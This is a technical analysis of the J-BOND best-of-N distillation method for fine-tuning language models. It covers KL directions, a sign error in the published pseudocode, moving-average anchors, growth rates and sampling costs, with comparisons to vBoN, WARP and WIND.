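For the very best answers, the gap between exact best-of-2 and the crude reward grows with each round. Ten perfect rounds of exact best-of-2 multiply the probability of these answers by 1,024. Ten rounds with the crude reward alone multiply it by about 660, or 1.91 per round. The forward part still trains the model toward the exact best-of-2 distribution, so J-BOND as a whole should fall somewhere between the two.

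A third reward value for answers that score between the two anchor samples could restore some incentive to improve answers that already rank near the top. For example, with a reward of −0.5 in the middle and −1.77 at the bottom, the expected reward would match log p at the median and match its slope at p = 1. Sessa and colleagues say they saw no gains from rewarding the intermediate case, but they don't list the values they tried.

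Noise is a bigger problem than bias. A median answer is penalized a quarter of the time, so its reward averages −0.69 with a standard deviation of 1.2. A single prompt therefore gives very little information about the quality of the policy's answer, and the method relies on averaging over many prompts and steps.

The share of penalized answers provides a simple check on training because it roughly measures how far the policy is ahead of the anchor. The policy's answer is the worst of the three, and so penalized, a third of the time when the policy and anchor are identical. This falls to a sixth once the policy has fully reached best-of-2 of its anchor.

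Sessa and colleagues also trained a second language model to predict an answer's quantile, the chance that a random reference answer scores no higher, from the prompt and the answer. This approach needed only one reference answer per prompt at each step. On the XSum summarization task with N = 8, it worked about as well as estimating each quantile from sampled answers. The reference policy was fixed in that experiment, but in J-BOND the quantiles shift as the anchor moves, so a learned model would have to be updated as they change.

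### Why both directions of KL

The choice between forward and backward KL affects the final result only if the policy can't match its target perfectly, because both divergences are zero when the two match. According to Dai and Du, a policy trained with forward KL spreads its probability over all the good answers it has seen but may also put some on bad answers, while one trained with backward KL avoids bad answers but may drop some good ones.

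The two parts also weight answers differently. When the policy and the anchor are still identical, the expected multiplier on an answer at quantile p, after subtracting the average, is 2p − 1 for the forward part, log p + 1 for the exact backward part, and 0.92 − 2.77(1 − p)² for the crude backward part.

| Quantile p | Forward | Exact backward | Crude backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.98 | −3.61 | −1.79 |
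| 0.1 | −0.80 | −1.30 | −1.32 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Moving from the 90th percentile to the top adds 0.20 to the forward multiplier but only about 0.03 to the crude backward one. At the bottom, the backward part has a much stronger effect. Supervised training on winners therefore contributes most to turning good answers into excellent ones, and the policy gradient contributes most to removing bad answers. This is a reason to combine them even when the policy is flexible enough to match any target.

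The choice of divergence may also affect diversity. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) prove that a student trained to convergence with forward KL has a higher average entropy than its teacher, by exactly the divergence that remains between them. Backward KL usually lowers entropy below the teacher's. Blends of the two fall in between, with a gradual change early in training and an abrupt one at convergence.

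These results apply only loosely to J-BOND. The proof assumes a fixed teacher and a converged student, while J-BOND changes its target at every step. Zucchet and Linderman also compare next-token distributions and use a different family of blends, so their experiments cannot determine which β is best.

When the policy is close to the target, the gradients of the forward and backward divergences agree to first order. A policy identical to its anchor starts 0.19 nats from best-of-2 in the forward direction and 0.31 in the backward direction. For direct distillation of best-of-16, the starting gaps are 1.84 and 12.2 nats. β should therefore have less influence on a single J-BOND step than on direct distillation with a large N, although small differences can build up over thousands of steps.

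A forward KL component doesn't guarantee lasting diversity either. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that the usual labels, "mass covering" for forward KL and "mode seeking" for backward KL, are too simple when KL is a penalty in reinforcement learning. The reward, the reference model and the penalty strength jointly determine the target. Under common settings, such as a weak penalty, that target is concentrated for either direction of KL. J-BOND's target also tends to concentrate, because the best-of-2 distribution of an improving anchor narrows over time for any β.

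### Tests of β

The first test used direct distillation on XSum, with a T5 policy and N = 8. Sessa and colleagues ran it with β = 0 (forward only), β = 0.5 and β = 1 (backward only). During training, they estimated quantiles from 16 sampled answers per prompt. Every 500 steps, they measured both divergences from best-of-8 using 32 samples.

Only the mixed run kept both divergences low. It also raised the average log quantile about as much as the backward-only run did, while the forward-only run raised it less. Runs with N = 4 and N = 16 showed the same pattern.

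A run trained on both divergences unsurprisingly does well on both. The log quantiles are more informative because they measure answer quality by the reward model's ranking. On that measure, adding the forward divergence did little or no harm, but it did not clearly help.

The second test used J-BOND itself, with the two-answer reward and the moving anchor, so it is more relevant to the question. Sessa and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with β = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and compared how much reward each run gained for a given KL from the reference policy. The mixed settings did better than either extreme, and β = 0.5 did best. This test appears only in the 2025 conference version. The preprint already used β = 0.5 for Gemma, based on the XSum results.

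The Gemma result supports mixing the two directions more strongly than it supports the exact value of 0.5. It comes from one model, one reward model and one set of conversational prompts, and Sessa and colleagues limit the claim about 0.5 to this example. The best β could also depend on the crude reward. With more accurate quantiles, the backward part would push the policy more strongly toward the highest-reward responses, so the best mix might give less weight to the forward part.

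### The sign of the extra penalty

The pseudocode in Algorithm 2 has a sign error. The objective in Equation 19 is to minimize the Jeffreys divergence plus γ · KL(π ‖ π_anchor). Minimizing the KL term should make an answer less likely when the policy favors it more than the anchor does, so ∇log π(y) should be multiplied by −γ times the log-ratio, as in the worked example. As printed, Algorithm 2 multiplies it by +γ times the log-ratio, which pushes the policy away from the anchor.

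The printed update has a sign error whether the optimizer descends or ascends it. The pseudocode multiplies the sum of the three gradients by −1. If the optimizer descends the result, the forward and backward parts are correct, but the penalty has the wrong sign. Ascending it would fix the penalty but make the winning answers less likely. In the July 2024 preprint, Sessa and colleagues put the minus signs inside the individual gradients, and the penalty has the same wrong sign there.

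The backward part already pulls the policy towards the anchor with weight β. With the correct sign, the penalty raises that weight to β + γ. With the printed sign, the weight becomes β − γ, so the settings in the worked example would cancel the pull exactly, and the multiplier on y would be −0.91 instead of −1.21. If γ were larger than β, the policy would be pushed away from the anchor.

The reported results match equation 19. Sessa and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma model with β = 0.5 and values of γ up to 2, and larger values of γ slowed the model's movement away from the reference policy. The printed sign should have had the opposite effect. The code behind the experiments therefore almost certainly used the correct sign, and an implementer should follow equation 19.

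For one prompt, the loss to minimize is

−(1 − β) · log π(y_win) − β · [R − B] · log π(y) + γ · [log π(y) − log π_anchor(y)] · log π(y),

where y_win is the better anchor answer, R is the return and B is the baseline. The software must treat the quantities in square brackets as constants when it differentiates.

That last condition is easy to miss. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that putting γ times the log-ratio into the loss and differentiating it automatically produces no penalty, even though the average log-ratio is the KL divergence. The log-ratio's derivative is ∇log π(y), which averages to zero over the policy's own answers because their probabilities always sum to 1. In a small simulation, a policy trained this way drifted further from the distribution it was supposed to approach.

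Tang and Munos give the correct gradient for descent as the log-ratio times ∇log π(y), which independently confirms the sign in equation 19. Differentiating half the squared log-ratio gives the same result. Differentiating a popular lower-variance estimate of KL instead gives the gradient of the KL in the opposite direction, from anchor to policy.

The log-ratio must also cover the whole answer. Many programs compute a separate penalty for each token and add them up, but this ignores the effect of early tokens on the divergence of later ones. In the worked example, the log-ratio of 0.30 is the sum over all the tokens of y, and it multiplies the gradient of each token.

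## The moving-average anchor and the speed of compounding

Iterative BOND copies the policy's weights into the anchor at the end of each round. J-BOND instead moves the anchor a little after every training step:

new anchor weights = (1 − η) · old anchor weights + η · policy weights.

This rule makes the anchor an exponential moving average (EMA) of all the policies so far. With η = 0.02, the latest policy supplies 2% of the anchor's weights, the one before it 1.96%, and the one k steps back 0.02 × 0.98^k. The anchor would copy the policy at every step if η were 1 and stay frozen if η were 0, in which case J-BOND would become direct distillation of best-of-2.

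Sessa and colleagues say that η = 0.02 roughly corresponds to copying the policy every 50 steps, which is 1/η. The policies in the moving average have a mean age of 49 steps, and if the policy stopped changing, the anchor would close 64% of the gap to it in 50 steps. The match is loose because periodic copying closes the whole gap at once, and its anchor is only about 25 steps old on average.

The starting model's weight in the average shrinks as (1 − η)^t. At η = 0.02, it is 13% after 100 steps, 0.6% after 250 and 0.004% after 500, so the anchor exerts no lasting pull towards the reference policy. Mixing the reference policy back in every round, however, can hold the effective n at a finite value.

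### Growth of 1 + η per step

Sessa and colleagues give no formula for how fast the effective n grows, but we can derive one from two simplifying assumptions: that the policy reaches best-of-2 of the current anchor at every step, and that averaging two models' weights has the same effect as taking a weighted geometric average of their probabilities.

Suppose the anchor has an effective n of m, so that its distribution is proportional to π_ref · p^(m−1), where p is the quantile under the reference policy. The policy is then proportional to π_ref · p^(2m−1). In the geometric average, the exponent of p is

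(1 − η)(m − 1) + η(2m − 1) = (1 + η)m − 1.

If the current anchor is best-of-m, the new anchor is best-of-(1 + η)m, so after t steps the effective n is (1 + η)^t. At η = 0.02, n doubles every log 2 / log 1.02 ≈ 35 steps.

Under the same assumptions, copying every 50 steps doubles the effective n every 50 steps. The EMA is faster because its gains compound within the interval, so 50 steps at 2% growth per step multiply n by 2.7.

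A constant doubling time also means that KL divergence rises steadily, since it grows with log n. At η = 0.02 it would rise by about 20 nats per 1,000 steps. Sessa and colleagues saw a roughly linear rise on Gemma 7B, which fits a constant doubling time but does not show how long it is.

Yang and colleagues analyse a general loop that includes this idealized anchor as a special case, with weight η on best-of-2, 1 − η on the current policy and zero on the reference policy. Their convergence theorem covers full replacement and loops that give the reference policy some weight, but not this case. For continuous rewards, the formula above shows that a slow anchor delays the growth of n but never caps it.

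### How good the geometric assumption is

Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) face the same gap between theory and practice in *EMAgnet*. They train agents to play two-player games against themselves, with a KL penalty that keeps each agent close to an average of its past versions. The theory they build on takes a geometric average of the probabilities in every game situation, which is impractical for a neural network, so they average the weights instead.

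The two operations agree if the network's token scores, before conversion to probabilities, change linearly with its weights. This is plausible when the anchor and policy are a few dozen small updates apart. Even then, the match is only approximate for a language model, because the network rescales its probabilities at every token rather than once per answer.

The second assumption matters mainly at the bottom of the ranking. Suppose the new anchor instead behaved like a mixture that takes 98% of its answers from the old anchor and 2% from the policy. The probability of the very best answers would still grow by a factor of 1 + η per step, because best-of-2 doubles that probability. But bad answers would last much longer. After 200 steps, about 2% of the mixture's answers would still fall below the reference policy's median, compared with practically none under geometric averaging.

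### Why real runs are slower

The first assumption is much less realistic, because one update on 128 prompts, with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and a noisy two-valued reward, cannot move the policy all the way to its anchor's best-of-2 distribution.

Suppose instead that each update closes a fraction κ of the remaining gap between the policy's effective n and its target. The effective n then settles into growth by a factor of 1 + s per step, where s is the positive solution of

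s² + (κ + η − 2κη)s − κη = 0.

Setting κ = 1 recovers s = η. The equation is symmetric in κ and η, so the policy's learning speed matters as much as the anchor's speed, and the slower of the two limits the growth. The last column of the table uses κ = 0.02 only as an illustration.

| η | Steps per doubling if the policy is always at its target | Steps per doubling if it closes 2% of the gap per step |
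|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70 | 123 |
| 0.02 | 35 | 83 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 56 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 46 |

With a lagging policy, making the anchor ten times faster speeds up compounding by a factor of only 2.7.

The lag also narrows the difference between moving the anchor by periodic copying and by EMA. Copying every 50 steps multiplies the effective n by 2 − (1 − κ)^50 each time. At κ = 0.02, this doubles n every 70 steps, compared with every 83 for the EMA. When κ is between 0.06 and 0.07, both methods double n about every 52 steps.

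A developer can estimate how fast the anchor's effective n is actually growing during a run from the share of policy answers that score below both anchor answers. If the policy's effective n is r times the anchor's, that share is 2/((r + 1)(r + 2)) for continuous rewards, and the anchor's effective n grows by a fraction of roughly η(r − 1) per step. A share of 24% would mean r ≈ 1.4. At η = 0.02, growth would be about 0.8% per step, less than half the ideal 2%. The estimate assumes geometric averaging and best-of-n-shaped policies, and the distillation errors described earlier can violate both assumptions.

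### How γ changes the growth rate

The effect of γ, the strength of the extra KL penalty, is easiest to see for the backward part alone, where the policy minimizes

KL(π ‖ target) + γ · KL(π ‖ π_anchor).

The solution is a weighted geometric average, with weight 1/(1 + γ) on the target and γ/(1 + γ) on the anchor. If the anchor has an effective n of m, the exponent of p becomes

[(2m − 1) + γ(m − 1)] / (1 + γ) = m · (2 + γ)/(1 + γ) − 1.

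A full round therefore multiplies the effective n by (2 + γ)/(1 + γ), or 1 + 1/(1 + γ), instead of 2. With an EMA anchor and a policy that always reaches this optimum, the effective n grows by a factor of 1 + η/(1 + γ) per step.

| γ | Growth per full round | Steps per doubling at η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 21 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 28 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 42 |

The penalty slows compounding but does not stop it, because the anchor it pulls the policy towards keeps moving. The growth factor therefore stays above 1 for every finite γ.

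The table should also describe the full method fairly well. J-BOND gives the backward part a weight of only β = 0.5, which would make γ matter more if there were no forward part. But the forward part also pulls the policy towards the target, and the two divergences are nearly equal when the policy and target are close.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, reach a similar result from the weights. They analyse a policy that follows a steady reward gradient while a KL penalty pulls it towards an EMA of itself. Their equations imply that the penalty multiplies the policy's long-run speed by

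η / (η + h),

where h is the product of the learning rate, the penalty strength and the sensitivity of the model's output to its weights in the direction of movement. With a fixed anchor, η is zero and the policy eventually stops. With any moving anchor it continues, and it slows most in the directions that change its output most.

### The Gemma ablations

The two Gemma 7B runs mentioned earlier, which gained equal reward at different KL, compared the two kinds of anchor with γ = 0. The run with the lower KL used an EMA with η = 0.02, and the other copied the policy into the anchor every 50 steps.

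Under the idealization, both runs would pass through the same best-of-n policies, so equal reward would mean equal KL. The extra KL in the copying run must therefore come from changes that did not improve the ranking of its answers. This is the clearest evidence for the EMA, although it comes from one pair of runs and one copying interval.

Sessa and colleagues tested different values of η and γ on the smaller Gemma 2B. With γ = 0, they tried η = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and reward rose faster with each increase in η. They report only reward for this comparison, so we don't know from it whether a faster anchor also leads to a higher KL for the same reward.

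They then fixed η at 0.05 and tried γ = 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. As noted earlier, the policy moved more slowly at larger γ, which fits the formula. Larger values also improved the trade-off between reward and KL, which the formula does not predict, since moving more slowly through the same policies would leave the trade-off unchanged. Like the EMA, the penalty seems to suppress changes that increase KL without raising reward.

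Lowering η might have the same effect as raising γ. In the idealization, η = 0.05 with γ = 1 compounds at the same rate as η = 0.025 with γ = 0. The published ablations never compare two such settings, so they don't show whether γ does anything that a smaller η would not.

### Why averaging weights might save KL

Sessa and colleagues attribute the EMA's advantage to lower variance, citing earlier work by an overlapping team. In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) also trained Gemma 7B with an EMA anchor, but used a standard reward objective with a KL penalty towards the anchor.

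One argument for an EMA anchor is that it has lower variance than a periodically copied one. Every update contains random error because it depends on a small batch of prompts and a few sampled answers. Periodic copying transfers the policy's current error into the anchor, and the policy then imitates that anchor's answers for 50 steps. An EMA averages many recent policies, so errors that differ between them partly cancel. If the errors in successive policies were independent, the anchor's error variance would be η/(2 − η) times that of a single policy, or about 1% at η = 0.02.

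The real reduction must be much smaller. A policy's weights are the sum of all its past updates, so an error made at step 100 stays in the weights unless later training corrects it. Averaging removes fluctuations that come and go within a few dozen steps, but not lasting mistakes. The Gemma ablation measured reward and KL, not variance, so it supports the claim that the EMA helps more directly than it supports this explanation of why.

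Ramé and colleagues give two further reasons. First, the penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model early on, then loosens automatically as the anchor moves. Second, an average of recent models often predicts better than any one of them, so the policy learns from a better teacher. They add that the average keeps useful information from the starting model. At their usual η of 0.01, however, the starting model's direct share of the average falls below 1% within 460 steps of a 9,000-step run. Any information that lasts longer must be carried by the later policies.

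The game results in *EMAgnet* give some support to the better-teacher idea. Maidment and colleagues measured how much a perfect opponent could gain against each agent, and it could often gain less against the averaged agent than against the latest one. But strategies in self-play tend to cycle, as when rock-paper-scissors players keep adapting to each other, and the average over a cycle can be close to the best mixed strategy. J-BOND's reward model ranks answers in a fixed order, so its training has no such cycles to average out.

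After training, *WARP* also averages the finished model with the one that training started from, which J-BOND does not do. The finished model usually gets a weight of 0.3. This averaging lowered KL proportionally more than reward, and the resulting models had a better trade-off between the two than those saved during training. A J-BOND developer who wanted a real pull back towards the reference policy could try this step without changing the training loop.

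### Anchors that move too slowly or too fast

Sessa and colleagues, summarizing earlier work on moving anchors, warn that updating the anchor too slowly limits optimization and updating it too fast makes training unstable. Most of the evidence comes from methods in which the anchor only constrains the policy and something else determines the direction of its updates. In J-BOND the anchor also determines the target, so a slow anchor limits progress even when γ is zero.

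*WARP* shows that a fixed anchor can limit the reward model's score. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the score levelled off at about −0.62. Lowering the strength to 0.01 raised the plateau to about −0.46. Without any penalty, the score climbed quickly, but KL reached 200 nats within about 1,000 steps and Ramé and colleagues stopped the run. An EMA anchor with a strength of 0.1 gave a better trade-off between reward and KL than any of these. All the scores came from the reward model used in training, so the comparison cannot show whether true reward also improved.

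The best evidence on fast anchors comes from Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and it normally measures the policy against a fixed reference model. They instead updated the reference model during training, either by an EMA at every step or by periodically copying the policy. GPT-4 then compared the resulting models' answers with those from ordinary DPO on 500 test prompts. The table shows some of the results for a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The remaining comparisons were ties.

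| Reference update | Summaries: wins and losses against DPO | Dialogue: wins and losses against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| EMA, η = 0.1 | 41.2%, 48.6% | 40.0%, 37.8% |
| EMA, η = 0.6 | 46.6%, 41.2% | 42.4%, 32.4% |
| EMA, η = 0.8 | 19.0%, 75.4% | 39.2%, 41.6% |
| Copy every 64 steps | 30.4%, 59.6% | 29.6%, 51.0% |
| Copy every 512 steps | 47.4%, 42.0% | 41.8%, 34.2% |

On summaries, the results collapse between η = 0.6 and η = 0.8, so a setting close to the best can also be close to failure. The 1/η rule fails here. By that rule, η = 0.6 is like copying about every two steps, yet it beat DPO, while copying every 64 steps lost badly. Gradual updates evidently work at much higher speeds than abrupt ones, at least in DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers and has no compounding selection.

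Gorbatovski and colleagues found almost no difference between the two kinds of update when the settings were well chosen. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions. The EMA version scored 27.3% and the copying version 27.7%, against 18.2% for ordinary DPO. Some of the EMA's advantage on Gemma 7B might also disappear if the copying run used a better interval than 50 steps.

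The best speed also depends on the task. Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine, and their best anchor moved 1% of the way to the policy every ten steps. (They define η as the share of the anchor that stays, so they write this as η = 0.99.) Their anchor moved about 20 times slower than J-BOND's does at η = 0.02. A slow anchor slows learning less in their method than in J-BOND because the reward for correct answers trains the policy directly.

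Replacing the fixed anchor with an EMA raised Zhang and Ba's average accuracy over seven question sets from 31.2% to 34.8%. A better estimate of the KL penalty then raised it to 42.3%, so the moving anchor accounted for the smaller part of the gain. The *WARP* recipe reached only 10.6% on the same task. Zhang and Ba attribute this to its use of the log-ratio of the whole answer, which penalizes each token for the divergence of all the tokens after it. J-BOND uses the same log-ratio. This gives the correct gradient for the stated objective, but the gradient may be too noisy to be useful over long chains of reasoning.

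Their analysis also shows that the gap between policy and anchor stays bounded only if h, the product defined above, is less than 2 − η. Raising η from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers this limit only from 1.99 to 1.9, so the limit cannot explain why fast anchors fail. The analysis holds the reward gradient constant, but in J-BOND the anchor's own answers determine the gradient. A fast anchor absorbs the policy's latest errors before training has corrected them, so the next target includes them too. On Gemma 2B, reward still rose faster at η = 0.1 than at lower values, so this must either become a problem for J-BOND only at a higher η or affect something other than reward.

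## Sampling cost compared with distilling a large n directly

A developer who wants best-of-1024 quality could skip the repeated rounds and distill best-of-1024 of the reference policy in a single run. Besides the risk of overoptimization, Sessa and colleagues name two obstacles. The forward part of the loss trains on best-of-N winners, and each winner requires generating N answers. The backward part requires estimating how the policy's own answers rank, and the target magnifies any error in that estimate because it is proportional to the quantile raised to the power N − 1.

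### Ranking excellent answers against ordinary ones

Only about one in 30,000 best-of-1024 answers falls below the reference policy's 99th percentile. Training therefore has to distinguish between answers within the top 1%, which a modest number of reference samples cannot do. On the XSum summarization task, Sessa and colleagues estimated quantiles from 16 samples per prompt. An answer at the 99th percentile beats all 16 samples 85% of the time, and one at the 99.9th percentile does so 98% of the time. Any answer that beats all 16 gets an estimated quantile of 1, so these two usually get the same estimate, although best-of-1024 should favor the better one by a factor of about 10,000.

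If one of the 16 samples does beat the 99th-percentile answer, its estimated quantile drops to 15/16, and its log weight in the target, 1023 · log p, falls from 0 to −66. The true value is −10.3. The errors nearly cancel on average, giving a mean estimate of about −10.6, but the standard deviation is 27, so a policy gradient would need a great many samples to average out the noise. A method that uses the weight p^1023 instead of its logarithm has a worse problem, because its average estimate is about 0.85 when the true value is about 0.00003.

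More samples reduce the error in the log weight, but the number needed grows with N. If only one in N reference answers would beat a given answer, its log weight estimated from k samples has a standard deviation of roughly √(N/k). Reducing this to half a nat takes k = 4N samples per prompt, or about 4,100 for N = 1024.

*Compute Aligned Training* (2026), which trains models for use with best-of-N at inference, ran into the same difficulty. It weights each answer by N · p^(N−1), where p is the answer's reward quantile, and ranking answers only within a small batch made this weight too noisy. It therefore compared each new answer's reward with those of the latest 4,000 answers. That works in an experiment where the reward depends only on the answer, because all answers can share one list. With many different prompts, each prompt would need its own list because the distribution of rewards differs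 between prompts. The method also caps the estimate of p at 0.999, and 64% of best-of-1024 answers lie above that quantile.

A moving anchor avoids the problem because the comparison answers improve along with the policy. The table shows three excellent answers when the anchor's effective n has reached 512. J-BOND penalizes an answer when it scores below both anchor answers.

| Percentile under the reference policy | Chance of beating 16 reference answers | Quantile under the anchor | Chance of scoring below two anchor answers |
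|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 85% | 0.006 | 99% |
| 99.9 | 98% | 0.60 | 16% |
| 99.99 | 99.8% | 0.95 | 0.2% |

Two answers from this anchor separate the three far better than 16 answers from the reference policy.

### A budget for best-of-1024

In the idealized case, where η = 0.02 doubles the effective n every 35 steps, J-BOND reaches an effective n of 1024 in 350 steps. With 128 prompts per batch and three answers per prompt, it generates 384 answers per step, or about 134,000 in all. Drawing a fresh best-of-1024 winner for every prompt over the same 350 steps requires about 46 million answers, roughly 340 times as many.

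Both methods compute gradients for only two answers per prompt, so the difference in compute comes from generating and scoring answers. Sessa and colleagues call generation the main bottleneck of online training because a language model produces its answers token by token.

Serving best-of-1024 takes 1,023 more generations per answer than sampling once from a distilled model. The J-BOND run would therefore save as many generations as its training used after about 130 answers, and the direct distillation run would do so after about 45,000.

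The idealized step count is certainly too low. If the policy closes only 2% of the gap to its target per step, n doubles every 83 steps and the run generates about 319,000 answers. J-BOND would reach the 46 million answers only after about 120,000 steps.

The assumption that direct distillation also takes 350 steps is just as arbitrary. The table gives the generations per prompt if it instead takes no more steps than a single round of best-of-2, counting one policy answer at every step. That step count is generous to direct distillation because its target is much further away.

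| Target N | Direct distillation, N + 1 | Repeated best-of-2, 3 · log₂ N |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 16 | 17 | 12 |
| 64 | 65 | 18 |
| 1024 | 1,025 | 30 |

Repeated Best-of-2 distillation saves no generations up to N = 8 and very few at N = 16. At N = 1024, it uses 34 times fewer generations than direct distillation, because each doubling of N adds a fixed number of generations to the repeated method but doubles the number the direct method needs.

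By the same count, a round of best-of-4 uses five generations per prompt and doubles n twice, so it needs 2.5 generations per doubling, compared with 3 for best-of-2. But its target is 0.64 nats from the anchor instead of 0.19, so a round would probably take more steps.

### Reusing samples from a fixed reference policy

The 46 million figure is for a developer who discards each batch after one step. The reference policy never changes, so a developer can generate its answers once and store them. With 5,000 training prompts, storing one best-of-1024 winner per prompt takes 5.1 million generations, however many times the developer reuses them. The developer can also use the same winners to try different learning rates. J-BOND cannot reuse its anchor answers because they go out of date as the anchor moves. Under the idealized budget, the stored set takes as many generations as 38 J-BOND runs.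 That is a lot for one final run but may be reasonable for a team that trains many variants.

Amini and colleagues' variational best-of-N (vBoN) uses only the backward KL, so it needs no best-of-N winners. Before training, it estimates the reference policy's score distribution for each prompt from M stored samples. N appears only as a number in the loss, so raising it requires no extra generations. In their experiments, training took as long as ordinary reinforcement learning once the estimates were in place.

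The preparation can take little compute when N is small. With N = 10 on the film-review task, Amini and colleagues found that 32 samples per prompt gave results competitive with those from larger samples, and collecting them took ten minutes on one A100 GPU. For 5,000 prompts, this requires 160,000 generations, close to the number J-BOND would ideally use to reach a far higher effective n. On a summarization task with N = 100, they used 200 samples per prompt and fitted a smooth curve to the estimates.

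To test how many samples the estimates need, they compared the score distribution estimated from M samples with one estimated from 600, for each of 5,000 prompts. At M = 250, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, found no significant difference for any prompt. This is reassuring for N = 10 but is weak evidence for N = 1024, because best-of-1024 depends on differences of 0.001, and with samples of 250 and 600 the test at the usual 5% level detects only gaps of about 0.10 or more.

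Sessa and colleagues object that storing estimates is feasible only for a small set of prompts, since training at scale can involve millions. With M = 200 samples per prompt, a million prompts would take 200 million generations. But the short run budgeted above uses at most 44,800 prompts over its 350 steps, which would take about 9 million generations.

### Learning the quantile instead of sampling it

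Estimates from samples treat every prompt separately, even when two prompts have nearly the same distribution of scores. The learned quantile model that Sessa and colleagues tried on XSum can share information between prompts. It starts as a copy of the reference policy and is trained to predict the probability that a random reference answer scores no higher than a given answer. That probability is exactly the quantile, and cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no classification, pushes the prediction towards it.

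The quantile model matched sampled estimates at N = 8 in the XSum test, where it was trained alongside the policy. A developer could also train it once and reuse it in later runs. It reduces sampling only for the backward part, since the forward part still needs a best-of-N winner, and it adds a second language model to train.

It is much less clear whether the approach would work for a very large N. Suppose an answer's true quantile is 0.999 and the model predicts 0.995. The mistake adds only 0.0024 nats to the classification loss, so training puts little pressure on the model to correct it. At N = 8 the mistake changes the answer's weight in the target by about 3%, but at N = 1024 it makes the weight 60 times too small.

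Sessa and colleagues suggest several refinements, such as assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution. A model could then extrapolate from ordinary answers to the top 0.1%, as the fitted curve in vBoN does. The accuracy of the extrapolation would depend on that assumption, and reward scores may not have normal tails.

### What the XSum runs establish about cost

In the XSum experiment described earlier, the iterative runs kept improving after direct distillation of up to best-of-16 had levelled off, and both followed about the same trade-off between reward and KL. The experiment did not measure a saving in samples, because it kept the earlier XSum setup of 16 samples per prompt for estimating quantiles. Even the n = 2 runs therefore drew far more answers than best-of-2 requires. Direct distillation was also tested only up to N = 16, where the saving would be small by the count above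 and 16 samples still give a usable ranking. The similar trade-off therefore means that repetition did no harm at small N. The problems of direct distillation should become severe only at an N of several hundred, beyond the range tested.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), whose method trains on quantile rewards with a KL penalty, helps explain why the trade-offs coincide. It shows that several rounds at a high penalty strength, each using the previous round's policy as the new reference, lead to the same optimum as one round at a low strength. For example, ten rounds at strength λ are equivalent to one at λ/10. The paper recommends repeated rounds as safer because each round moves the policy less and trains on answers from a recent model.

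In that result, ten rounds divide the strength by only ten because the rewards stay the same from round to round. Iterative BOND instead re-ranks answers against each new anchor, so ten rounds of best-of-2 at strength 1 are equivalent to a single round at strength 1/1023.

### The Gemma comparison with vBoN

Sessa and colleagues also compared J-BOND with vBoN on the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, setting vBoN's N to 4, 8, 64, 128 and 512. The reward and KL that each vBoN run reached depended on its N. J-BOND's reward and KL kept rising steadily, and it gained more reward than vBoN for a given KL. They credit both the moving anchor and the use of both KL directions.

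The vBoN runs in this comparison departed from Amini and colleagues' method by using J-BOND's crude reward, because precomputing quantiles was impractical for the large prompt set. This reward is −log 16 for an answer that scores below both of two reference answers, and 0 otherwise. It suits J-BOND because the policy stays close to its anchor, so between a sixth and a third of answers receive the penalty. With a fixed reference policy, however, an improved policy hardly ever receives it. At an effective n of 16, the penalty applies to 0.65% of answers, which is less than one per batch of 128. At an effective n of 64, it applies to about one answer in every 17 batches.

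The crude reward also changes what vBoN aims at. With a KL penalty of strength 1/(N−1), the best policy has a density over reference quantiles proportional to

16^(−(N−1)(1−p)²).

For large N, this is half of a bell curve peaking at p = 1, and its width shrinks only as 1/√N. For continuous rewards, we can convert its mean quantile into an effective n and compare how much each target raises the probability of the very best answers.

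| N set in vBoN | Effective n by mean quantile | Factor for the best answers, crude reward | Factor for the best answers, exact best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 8 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 8 |
| 64 | 22 | 15 | 64 |
| 128 | 32 | 21 | 128 |
| 512 | 66 | 42 | 512 |

Even a perfectly trained run with N = 512 would therefore behave more like best-of-66, and would favor the very best answers less than best-of-66 does. Repeating the distillation with the same crude reward works much better, since ten rounds multiply the probability of the best answers by about 660.

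The experiment is a fair test of how to use two comparison answers per prompt, and J-BOND, with its moving anchor, clearly does better. But we cannot conclude that J-BOND would beat vBoN with well-estimated quantiles. We also cannot isolate the effect of the anchor, because J-BOND included the forward part, which improved the trade-off in the separate test of β. A vBoN run on a few thousand prompts, with several hundred stored samples for each, would be more informative.

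### WIND and the case against iterative BOND

By contrast, Yang and colleagues call iterative BOND "prohibitively expensive in practice" because every round has to collect several answers per prompt. They propose WIND, which uses the win rate instead of its logarithm as the payoff, to reach nearly the same limit with less computation.

If w(y) is the chance that y beats an answer from the current policy, one exact WIND update is

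log π_new(y) = [log π(y) + aλ · log π_ref(y) + a · w(y)] / (1 + aλ) + constant,

where a is a step size and λ is the strength of the pull towards the reference policy. In practice the algorithm works as follows.

1. Draw two answers, y and y′, from the current policy for each prompt.
2. Ask a preference model which of the two is better, and record 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses.
3. Put this single result in place of w(y) in the formula to get a target value.
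4. Train the policy by least squares to output the target value for y.

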